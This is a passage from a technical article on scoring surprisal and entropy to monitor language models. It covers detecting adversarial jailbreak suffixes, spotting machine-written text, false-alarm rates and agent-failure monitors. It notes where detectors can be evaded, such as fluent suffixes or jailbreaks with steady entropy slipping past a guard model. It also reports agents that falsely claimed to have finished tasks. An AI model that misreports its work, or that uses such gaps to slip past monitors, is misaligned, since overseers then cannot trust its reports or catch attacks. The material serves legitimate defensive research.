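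Excess surprisal may work well on gibberish suffixes but poorly on fluent ones, though the experiment did not test it. If entropy rises inside a fluent suffix, subtracting it removes part of the signal that distinguishes the attack. In the gibberish suffixes of the earlier demonstration, surprisal was often high where entropy was low, so subtracting entropy would remove little of the signal.

#### Harder conditions

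An operator has to set the threshold before seeing new attacks. In the test that best imitates this, Alshaalan and Rodrigues set the threshold without one family of attacks and then tested on that family. The average F1 fell to between 0.45 and 0.49, and the earlier advantage in F1 over the windowed filter disappeared, with the filter ahead by 0.01 to 0.02. The AUROC remained comparable with the filter's. Part of the fall in F1 probably comes from the mix of prompts, because the honest set produces far more false alarms than there are attacks in a single family, which lowers precision.

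A separate experiment on Llama-2-7B drew honest prompts from a distribution with two or three times the perplexity of the fluent attacks. It used 724 attacks and 765 to 790 honest prompts, with a new threshold for each condition.

| Honest prompts' perplexity, relative to fluent attacks | Entropy change, AUROC | Entropy change, false-positive rate | Windowed perplexity, AUROC | Windowed perplexity, false-positive rate |
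|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.84 | 29% | 0.81 | 37% |
| Twice as high | 0.89 | 20% | 0.73 | 49% |
| Three times as high | 0.90 | 18% | 0.67 | 99% |

This result is the clearest case for comparing a prompt with a baseline rather than using its perplexity directly, because a benign prompt can be hard to predict throughout without a sustained rise in entropy. But false-positive rates of 18% to 29% are far too high for a filter that blocks prompts. The rates on everyday traffic may be lower, since the researchers selected these prompts for their high perplexity.

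The detector could be used to decide which prompts to send to LLaMA Guard, a language model that classifies text as safe or unsafe and takes about half a second per prompt. In a stream of 17,297 prompts, 4.2% of them attacks, this avoided 22.3% of the calls to the first version of LLaMA Guard and 16.7% of those to the second. A higher threshold avoided 42.2% and 33.8% with almost no change in F1, but the share of attacks detected with the first version fell from 85% to 82%.

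The stream contained only suffix attacks, the kind the detector looks for. A handwritten jailbreak with steady entropy could bypass the guard model, even if the guard would have recognised it. Alshaalan and Rodrigues leave attacks at the start of a prompt and attacks hidden in retrieved documents to future work.

### Judging a token by its neighbours

A rare surname and a fragment of an adversarial suffix can have the same surprisal, but the surname usually appears among ordinary words. In *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2023) use this difference in context to label each token as normal (c = 0) or adversarial (c = 1).

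They begin with a likelihood ratio. For a normal token, the probability p₀ comes from a language model. For an adversarial one, they assume that every printable token is equally likely, which gives a constant p₁. They acknowledge that real attack programs are more complicated than this. The method then finds the labels that minimise

Σᵢ −[(1 − cᵢ) log p₀,ᵢ + cᵢ log p₁] + λ Σᵢ |cᵢ₊₁ − cᵢ| + μ Σᵢ cᵢ

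The first sum is the surprisal of the prompt under the chosen labels. The second adds a penalty λ wherever the label changes between neighbouring tokens. The third raises or lowers the overall penalty for adversarial labels to reflect how common the operator expects attacks to be.

The middle term keeps isolated rare words from being labelled adversarial. Suppose λ is 5, μ is 0, and labelling an unusual token as adversarial lowers the first sum by 3. Labelling a single unusual token in the middle of a prompt requires two label changes, which add a penalty of 10, so the token stays normal. Labelling ten such tokens in a row lowers the sum by 30 for the same penalty, so the method labels all ten as adversarial. If λ is zero, the method labels each token independently. If λ is very large, the whole prompt gets one label, and the method becomes a whole-prompt filter, with the same dilution problems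 on long requests.

A second version of the method uses the same quantities to calculate the probability that each token, or the whole prompt, is adversarial. For one request about stealing from a charity, the probability that the prompt contained no adversarial text was 0.99997 without an adversarial suffix and about 10⁻²⁷ with one. These extreme values depend on the simplified assumption about attacks, so an operator should not read them as real odds.

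Using the 124-million-parameter GPT-2, both versions correctly classified all 107 prompts with GCG suffixes and all 107 without. They also located the suffixes well. The second version labelled 98% of the suffix tokens as adversarial, and about 90% of the tokens it labelled adversarial belonged to a suffix.

However, the test was easy because the prompts without suffixes were plainly worded requests. They included no pasted code, mathematical notation or mixed languages, all of which can contain long runs of improbable tokens. A neighbour-based method would treat such a run much as it treats a suffix. Hu and colleagues also say that the method depends on attacks having high perplexity and forming continuous stretches. It corrects for scattered rare words, but a fluent suffix contains few improbable tokens for it to detect.

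### When low surprise is the warning sign

Detectors of machine-written text look for low rather than high perplexity. A language model tends to choose tokens that language models find predictable, so low perplexity suggests a machine author. But the prompt also affects perplexity, and the detector usually does not have it. Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, call this the capybara problem. When they asked GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara who is an astrophysicist, the answer had high perplexity because the subject was strange.

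Their remedy, Binoculars, uses two similar language models, M₁ and M₂. It divides the text's average surprisal under M₁ by a cross-perplexity term, which measures how surprising one model's predictions are to the other:

B = average surprisal under M₁ / average cross-entropy of M₁ and M₂

The cross-entropy at each position is

−Σ p₁(v) log p₂(v), summed over every token v in the vocabulary

If the two models were identical, the score would be surprisal divided by ordinary entropy. When they differ, the denominator is larger than the entropy of M₁, which helps explain why text from a model like M₁ tends to score below 1. Human writing has a mean score of about 1, and the threshold is 0.901.

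The capybara text had an average surprisal of 2.20 nats, well above the usual level for either human or machine text. Its Binoculars score was 0.73, which implies a cross-entropy of about 3.0 nats. The text was less surprising than the two models' predictions implied for those contexts, so Binoculars correctly classified it as machine-written.

Without any training on ChatGPT's output, Binoculars detected over 90% of ChatGPT-written texts across news, fiction and student essays, with a false-positive rate of 0.01%, or one human text in 10,000. The correction also worked when the machine's text was in an unusual style. When Hans and colleagues asked a model to write like a pirate, the detection rate fell by only about one percentage point.

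One study found that earlier commercial detectors wrongly flagged between 48% and 76% of a set of essays by people learning English as AI-written. Binoculars correctly classified 99.67% of a different set of such essays, both before and after someone corrected the grammar. These tests used text from 2023 or earlier, so they don't show how well Binoculars, using the same pair of models, would recognise the writing of current chatbots.

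Dividing by cross-perplexity does not help with text that the models have memorised. Binoculars gave the US Constitution a score of 0.76 and classified three of 11 famous texts as machine-written. The score measures how likely a similar language model is to produce the text, and a model that has memorised the Constitution can produce it easily. Flagging such text is a false alarm for an operator removing machine-written pages from a collection, but it may be useful to someone looking for plagiarism.

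*Fast-DetectGPT* (2023) makes a similar correction by sampling alternative tokens for the same contexts and comparing their probabilities with those of the actual text. The score is typically around 3 for machine-written text and close to 0 for human writing. Both methods rely on the principle that an author's choices are more informative when a detector considers what else the author could have written.

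### Choosing what to subtract

Correcting a surprise score with a second measurement works only if that measurement captures the irrelevant variation and not the fault itself. Suppose a bank fine-tunes a model on Polish documents, starting from a general model that predicts Polish poorly. An unrelated Polish recipe might average 4 bits of surprisal per token under the fine-tuned model and 7 under the general one. Over 100 tokens, the likelihood ratio favours the bank's documents by 300 bits, merely because the recipe is in Polish. The fine-tuned model's likelihood alone might have avoided this error.

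Binoculars shows a milder form of this problem in practice. In languages that were rare in its models' training data, such as Urdu, it often classified machine-written text as human, though it seldom classified human text as machine-written. Hans and colleagues suspect that the two Falcon models it uses are too weak in those languages. Alshaalan and Rodrigues's detector may instead raise false alarms if the system prompt is in plain English and users write in another language or paste in technical material. Alshaalan and Rodrigues recommend checking the false-positive rate separately for different languages and subjects.

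A correction can also remove something the operator wanted to detect. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (2021) distinguishes changes in a text's background from changes in its meaning. Across 14 pairs of English datasets, methods based on a text's probability detected background changes better than methods based on a classifier's confidence. A likelihood ratio that cancels the background loses some of this ability. That is reasonable if the difference in style is harmless, but not if an unfamiliar style is the sign that an account has a new user.

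Subtracting entropy from surprisal can discard the most useful part of the signal in a model's own answers. High entropy in a prompt often reflects the subject and is harmless, but in an answer it may be the evidence that the model is guessing. The model that guessed the weekday of a treaty had equal surprisal and entropy, so its excess surprisal would be zero even though it is usually wrong. Excess surprisal is also zero on average for every token that a model samples from its own distribution, whether the resulting statement is true or false.

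Rubenbauer, Steindl and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of Adversarial Prompts with Model Predictive Entropy*, therefore keep the surprisal of the answer and correct for unimportant words instead. Their method removes each token in turn and measures how much the meaning of the sentence changes. It then weights each token's surprisal by its share of the total change:

score = Σᵢ surprisal(xᵢ) × weight(xᵢ), with the weights adding up to 1

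Because the method weights surprise by meaning, an improbable filler word has little effect on the score. The method needs only the first ten tokens of an answer, and a high score suggests that a jailbreak has pushed the model away from its usual responses. Scores were higher for jailbreak prompts than for either harmless requests or openly harmful ones, which models usually refuse in predictable words. The tests were small, with 50 manually checked examples in one and 600 prompts in another. The researchers note that the method has limits on particular models and against attackers who adapt to it. A harmless request for an unusual poem could also produce important words that are hard to predict, and weighting by meaning would not remove that surprise.

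## How should a monitor act on a high score?

Attacks and serious faults are rare, so even a score that separates them well from ordinary cases can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a chatbot receives a million requests, 100 of them attacks, and its monitor detects 90% of attacks but also flags 1% of legitimate requests. The monitor flags 90 attacks and 9,999 legitimate requests, so fewer than one alarm in 100 is true.

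Bayes' rule gives the same result in odds:

odds after an alarm = base-rate odds × likelihood ratio = (100 / 999,900) × (0.90 / 0.01) ≈ 1/111

An alarm multiplies the odds of an attack by 90, but those odds start at about 1 to 10,000. For half the alarms to be true, this multiplier, the likelihood ratio, would have to be close to 10,000. A monitor that still detected 90% of attacks could then flag only 90 legitimate requests in the million, a false-positive rate of 0.009%.

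Test sets tend to hide this problem because attacks are far more common in them than in normal use. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, reviewed eleven evaluations and found that attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test cases. They calculated that if only 2% of sessions were attacks, one of their own detectors, with an AUROC of 0.879, would raise about 12 false alarms for every true one. At an attack rate of 0.1%, only one in 250 of its alarms would be true.

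Language models that check papers for fabricated citations have the same difficulty. According to *HALLMARK* (2026), if 2% of citations were fabricated, about 24 of every 25 citations that GPT-5.1 flagged would be real, which implies a likelihood ratio of about 2. Even the best tool would raise four or five false alarms for each fabricated citation it caught.

*PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests whether a monitor can predict a model's misconduct before it happens, assumes a base rate of 8%. It counts a monitor as informative if the monitor misses at most 25% of bad cases and at least 70% of its alarms are true. A monitor that just met both conditions would have a false-positive rate of about 3%. In the chatbot example, fewer than one in 300 of its alarms would be true.

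### Weighing a missed attack against a blocked request

Most alarms can be false and blocking can still be the right response, because the two kinds of error may have very different costs. Blocking a request does more good than harm, on average, if

likelihood ratio of its score > (cost of a false block / cost of a miss) × (legitimate requests / attacks)

If missing an attack is as bad as refusing a legitimate request, the chatbot needs a likelihood ratio of about 10,000 to justify refusing a request, but only about 10 if missing an attack is 1,000 times as bad. The ratio applies to each request's own score, and a score just above the threshold may be much weaker evidence of an attack than the average alarm.

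A milder response can tolerate more false alarms. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) considers a system that inserts a low-confidence tag into a half-written answer when a monitor flags it. The tag makes the model more likely to go back and revise, which can rescue an answer that has gone wrong but can also spoil a correct one. The share of true alarms must exceed

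break-even precision = loss on correct answers / (gain on wrong answers + loss on correct answers)

If the tag raised accuracy by 20 percentage points on wrong answers and lowered it by 5 on correct ones, it would help overall as long as more than 20% of alarms were true.

Operators seldom know the base rate or how much harm each kind of error does, so they usually limit one kind of error. In *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026) limit false alarms when the fault is a model repeating itself until it runs out of space. They suggest limiting missed cases instead when the fault is harmful content, since a miss may do more harm than a false alarm.

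Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, show how to set such a limit with a statistical guarantee. Given n safe examples, the operator chooses the most sensitive threshold at which the number k that raise an alarm satisfies

(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ chosen false-positive rate

With 99 safe examples and a 5% limit on false alarms, at most four of the examples may raise an alarm. Adding 1 to both counts allows for the small sample, and (4 + 1)/(99 + 1) is exactly 5%. The limit is guaranteed only on average over the samples the operator might have drawn, and only if future safe cases come from the same population.

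### When the population changes

That condition often fails, as it did when Tehabsim and colleagues moved thresholds from curated instructions to real users' prompts. Abbasi and colleagues found a larger effect when an agent's tools were new to the detector. When they hid the names of all the tools that one detector had learned, its false-positive rate rose from 19% to 66%. With no familiar tools, the part of its input that counted tool calls was all zeros. The detector had rarely seen this pattern in training, and its learned weights treated it as a sign of attack.

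In new domains such as banking or email, the same detector flagged 50% to 72% of harmless sessions. Resetting its threshold to restore the old alarm rate, using 200 unlabelled sessions from the new domain, reduced its average false-positive rate to between 22% and 31%. But a similar adjustment left another detector finding only 12% to 27% of attacks.

The share of alarms that are true also depends on the kind of harmless traffic. The detector with the AUROC of 0.879 flagged 12% of ordinary harmless sessions but 39% of harmless sessions designed to be hard to classify. At an attack rate of 2%, 11.7% of alarms would be true if all the harmless traffic were ordinary, and 3.9% if all of it were hard. A false-positive rate measured on simple questions is therefore a poor guide for a service whose users include security researchers.

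### False alarms in long agent runs

A monitor is more likely to find something improbable in a long agent run than in a short one, just as it is in a long answer. Schirmer and colleagues count a safe run as a false alarm if any of its steps crosses the threshold. To limit false alarms to 5% of safe runs, an operator can take the highest score from each of many safe runs and set the threshold so that only 5% of those scores exceed it. This works even though the steps of a run are not independent.

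Yan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing*, examined 510 alarms from three mainstream safety monitors (AgentDoG, Granite Guardian and StepGuard). In four combinations of monitor and test collection, 39.4% to 57.9% of the alarms were for safe runs. These monitors are models trained to judge whether behaviour is safe, so the result shows that even a monitor that examines the meaning of an agent's actions can raise many false alarms. It does not measure the error rate of likelihood scores. The share of false alarms would probably be higher in ordinary use, where unsafe runs are rarer than in a safety benchmark.

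Raising the threshold would not have solved the problem of false alarms. When Yan and colleagues sorted the alarms by the monitors' scores, the 27 that looked safest included 12 false alarms, about as many as a random selection would contain.

Their remedy is a separate model that ranks alarms by how likely they are to be false. For each combination, it learns from 40 runs that are known to be safe and raised no alarm, and from a pool of unlabelled alarms. A simple classifier trained on these two groups would mostly relearn the monitor's decisions, because the monitor had accepted every safe example. The method therefore adjusts the safe examples to resemble runs that almost raised an alarm. It also reduces the training penalty for rating an alarm as safe when the alarm looks plausibly false. Finally, it combines the rankings of several such models and refines the result using similarities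 among the alarms.

The first 27 alarms in the new ranking included about 23 false ones, compared with 17 for the best earlier method of this kind. On another 4,054 alarms, the first 5% of the ranking included 94 false alarms, up from 66. Reviewers could use the ranking to clear false alarms quickly, but about four of the first 27 were genuine, so Yan and colleagues use it to prioritise human review and leave every original alarm in force.

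### Token probabilities against behaviour

Token probabilities have been poor at detecting problems that unfold over many steps. Schirmer and colleagues monitored a small model, Mistral-7B, as it solved mathematics problems, and scored each step by its least probable token. This score detected about half of the wrong solutions, with a false-positive rate of about 30%. A separate model trained to check mathematical steps detected over 90%.

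*CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. The main agent solved 290 of 361 tasks, and 64 of its 71 failures ended with a claim of success. The paper studied token probabilities in a weaker, open-weight agent, UI-TARS-1.5-7B. That agent claimed 214 times to have finished a task, and 118 of those claims were false. The best score based on token log-probabilities separated false claims from true ones with an AUROC of 0.687. Several signals based only on the agent's behaviour did better.

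CURA monitors behaviour, such as how much the agent writes, how often it mentions changing its approach, and whether it keeps returning to the same screens. It also measures how far each new screen differs from what a model fitted to successful runs predicts. CURA combines these signals in a running total and sets its alarm threshold using successful runs alone. With the limit on false alarms set at 10%, it flagged 42% of the main agent's failures and 6.6% of its successes, which gave 30 true alarms and 19 false ones. The true alarms came a median of 31 steps before the run ended. The ratio of true to false alarms is good, but it depends on a fifth of the runs having failed. If only 1% of runs failed, about 94% of the alarms would be false.

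Adding the unexpected-screen measure raised the AUROC for the main agent's failures from 0.803 to 0.828, so surprise about behaviour, rather than wording, can be useful. The measure brought no such gain for the weaker agent. The total number of tokens written, used alone, reached an AUROC of 0.802, which was not significantly worse than the full combination. CURA missed all five failures in the media player and the word processor, where the agent tended to make its mistake quickly and then report success. When Kumar and colleagues gave the agent a stronger planning model without resetting the threshold, the false-alarm rate tripled.

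*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) describes another detector fitted only to healthy runs. It predicts a numerical summary of the agent's next step, covering the text, the tool used, the time taken and the surprisal of the tokens. It raises an alarm when its accumulated prediction error passes a threshold, which is set so that a fixed share of healthy runs, usually 5%, raise an alarm. The detector caught between 48% and 100% of runs in which the agent got stuck in a loop, depending on the collection, but at most 20% of runs in which a tool returned the wrong document.

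Removing the token-surprisal measurements left the average AUROC unchanged on four collections. Moving the detector to an agent based on a different model reduced the AUROC to 0.527 and raised the false-alarm rate to 75%. Refitting it on the new agent's healthy runs brought the AUROC back to 0.885.

On a collection from another research group, the detector had an AUROC of 0.745 but caught only 4.8% of failures at the threshold set for a 5% false-positive rate. If the actual rate was 5%, successful runs triggered alarms about as often as failed ones, so an alarm was no evidence of failure. Most of the failed runs ended within three steps, which left little time for errors to accumulate.

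### Treating surprise as a reason to investigate

A monitor can also respond to surprise by looking for its cause. Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, propose such a system and illustrate it with an assistant that answers clinicians' questions about medication. A clinician asks about taking two drugs together, and the assistant replies that no special review or monitoring is needed. During an earlier period of accepted operation, 96% of answers to such questions had been cautious, for example by citing a source or recommending a review. Confident answers with no source or recommendation had a probability of 0.04, so this one has a surprisal of

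−ln 0.04 = 3.219 nats

The score is above the threshold of 2.5, so CENTRY flags the answer for investigation. Banerjee and Raju state that the score does not prove that the answer is harmful, and CENTRY does not determine whether the medical content is true. It scores the type of answer rather than the exact words, so it does not penalise a rare drug name or unusual phrasing.

CENTRY then estimates, for every interaction and whether or not the surprise is high, whether the likely source of risk is the assistant's data, its hardware or its model. In the example, the data get a risk rating of 0.977 and the hardware and model each get less than 0.04, partly because the system has learned from past cases in which a poorly documented source led to similar answers. Any rating above 0.9 triggers the strictest response. The assistant must stop using the doubtful source, and two approved sources must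 agree before it gives a confident answer. The operator can later reverse these changes.

The numbers are invented for illustration, so they are not evidence that the method works. A threshold of 2.5 nats flags any type of answer with a probability below about 8%. If 4% of answers in normal operation were of the confident type, the system would flag that 4% even when nothing was wrong. The explanation step could reduce the harm from those false alarms, but only if the true cause is among the three that the designers allowed for.

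### From logging to blocking

The table compares four responses by what each costs when the alarm is false.

| Response | Cost of a false alarm | Benefit of a true alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Log the case | Storage and some loss of privacy | Helps a later investigation, but does not stop the harm |
| Run a second check | Computing time and a short delay | Stops the harm if the check confirms the alarm |
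| Ask a person | Staff time and a longer delay | Stops the harm if the reviewer recognises it in time |
| Block at once | A legitimate user gets no answer, or a sound task ends early | Stops the harm immediately |

Responses that take little time or compute can reduce the number of cases that need more demanding ones. Alshaalan and Rodrigues, for example, used entropy to reduce calls to a guard model. Suppose the chatbot's 10,089 alarms go through a second check that also detects 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of legitimate requests. If the two checks make independent errors, 81 true alarms and about 100 false ones remain. At five minutes each, a person could review them in 15 hours instead of 841, but the second check would miss nine attacks that the first one caught.

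Different monitors' errors are often not independent. A security researcher's message that quotes an adversarial suffix might set off both a perplexity filter and a classifier trained on attacks. Two monitors can also miss different problems. When Dubey tested Gemini 2.5 Flash as a judge, it detected every case of an agent drifting from its goal but only 18% of cases in which the agent's context had been corrupted. The detector fitted to healthy runs caught all the corruption cases in the same collection. If the judge had to confirm each of the detector's alarms, it would dismiss most of those cases.

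For some faults, a second check can use fixed rules instead of another score. Dubey's program uses an agent's tool results to recalculate the total the agent reports. It detected 60% of failures and raised no false alarms in 63 healthy runs, while the behavioural detector caught 54% with a false-positive rate of 17%. The program works only where the correct answer follows from the tool results.

Restarting an agent from an earlier step is another alternative to stopping it. *TrajAD* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a trained checker that halts the agent at a faulty step and returns it to the step before to try again. In Dubey's experiment, sending flagged runs back to the last step at which the agent had gathered facts rescued 45% of failures, compared with 16% for a control that only sampled again. Overall task success rose from 52% to 73%, with about one extra model call per run.

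Kumar and colleagues compared two responses to a high score. Stopping every flagged run, at a threshold with 10% false alarms, would have reduced the share of tasks solved from 80.3% to 72.3%. They also used a more sensitive threshold to call in a stronger model, Claude Opus 5, which could correct the agent or make it plan again. With this help, 23 runs that had originally failed now succeeded. They also called in the stronger model on 46 runs that had originally succeeded, and eight of those failed when repeated. The net gain of 15 tasks raised the share solved to 84.5%. Some of these changes were probably due to chance, since an agent can succeed on one attempt at a task and fail on another.

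An alarm must also come early enough for the response to help. De Negri and colleagues compared monitors for runaway repetition in three models. In two of the models, classifiers that read internal activations gave a warning before most loops, typically 137 to 232 tokens ahead. Scores based on entropy or token probability gave early warnings little more often than random alarms. A high score of this kind might justify cutting off a loop that has begun, but not intervening to prevent one.

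Tolerating many false alarms is easiest to justify when the harm is severe and review takes little effort. In the chatbot example, having a person review all 10,089 alarms would take about nine hours for each attack found. That would be a poor use of time if the attacks only produced spam, but worthwhile if one of them could help somebody make a biological weapon. The system would have to hold back each flagged answer until the review was finished, and the reviewers would have to stay attentive through more than 100 false alarms for each true one. Yan and colleagues cite research showing that repeated false warnings make people less willing to respond to later ones. Blocking every flagged request would avoid the need for review but turn away 9,999 legitimate users. A perplexity filter could disproportionately block people who write in a dialect that the scoring model predicts poorly.
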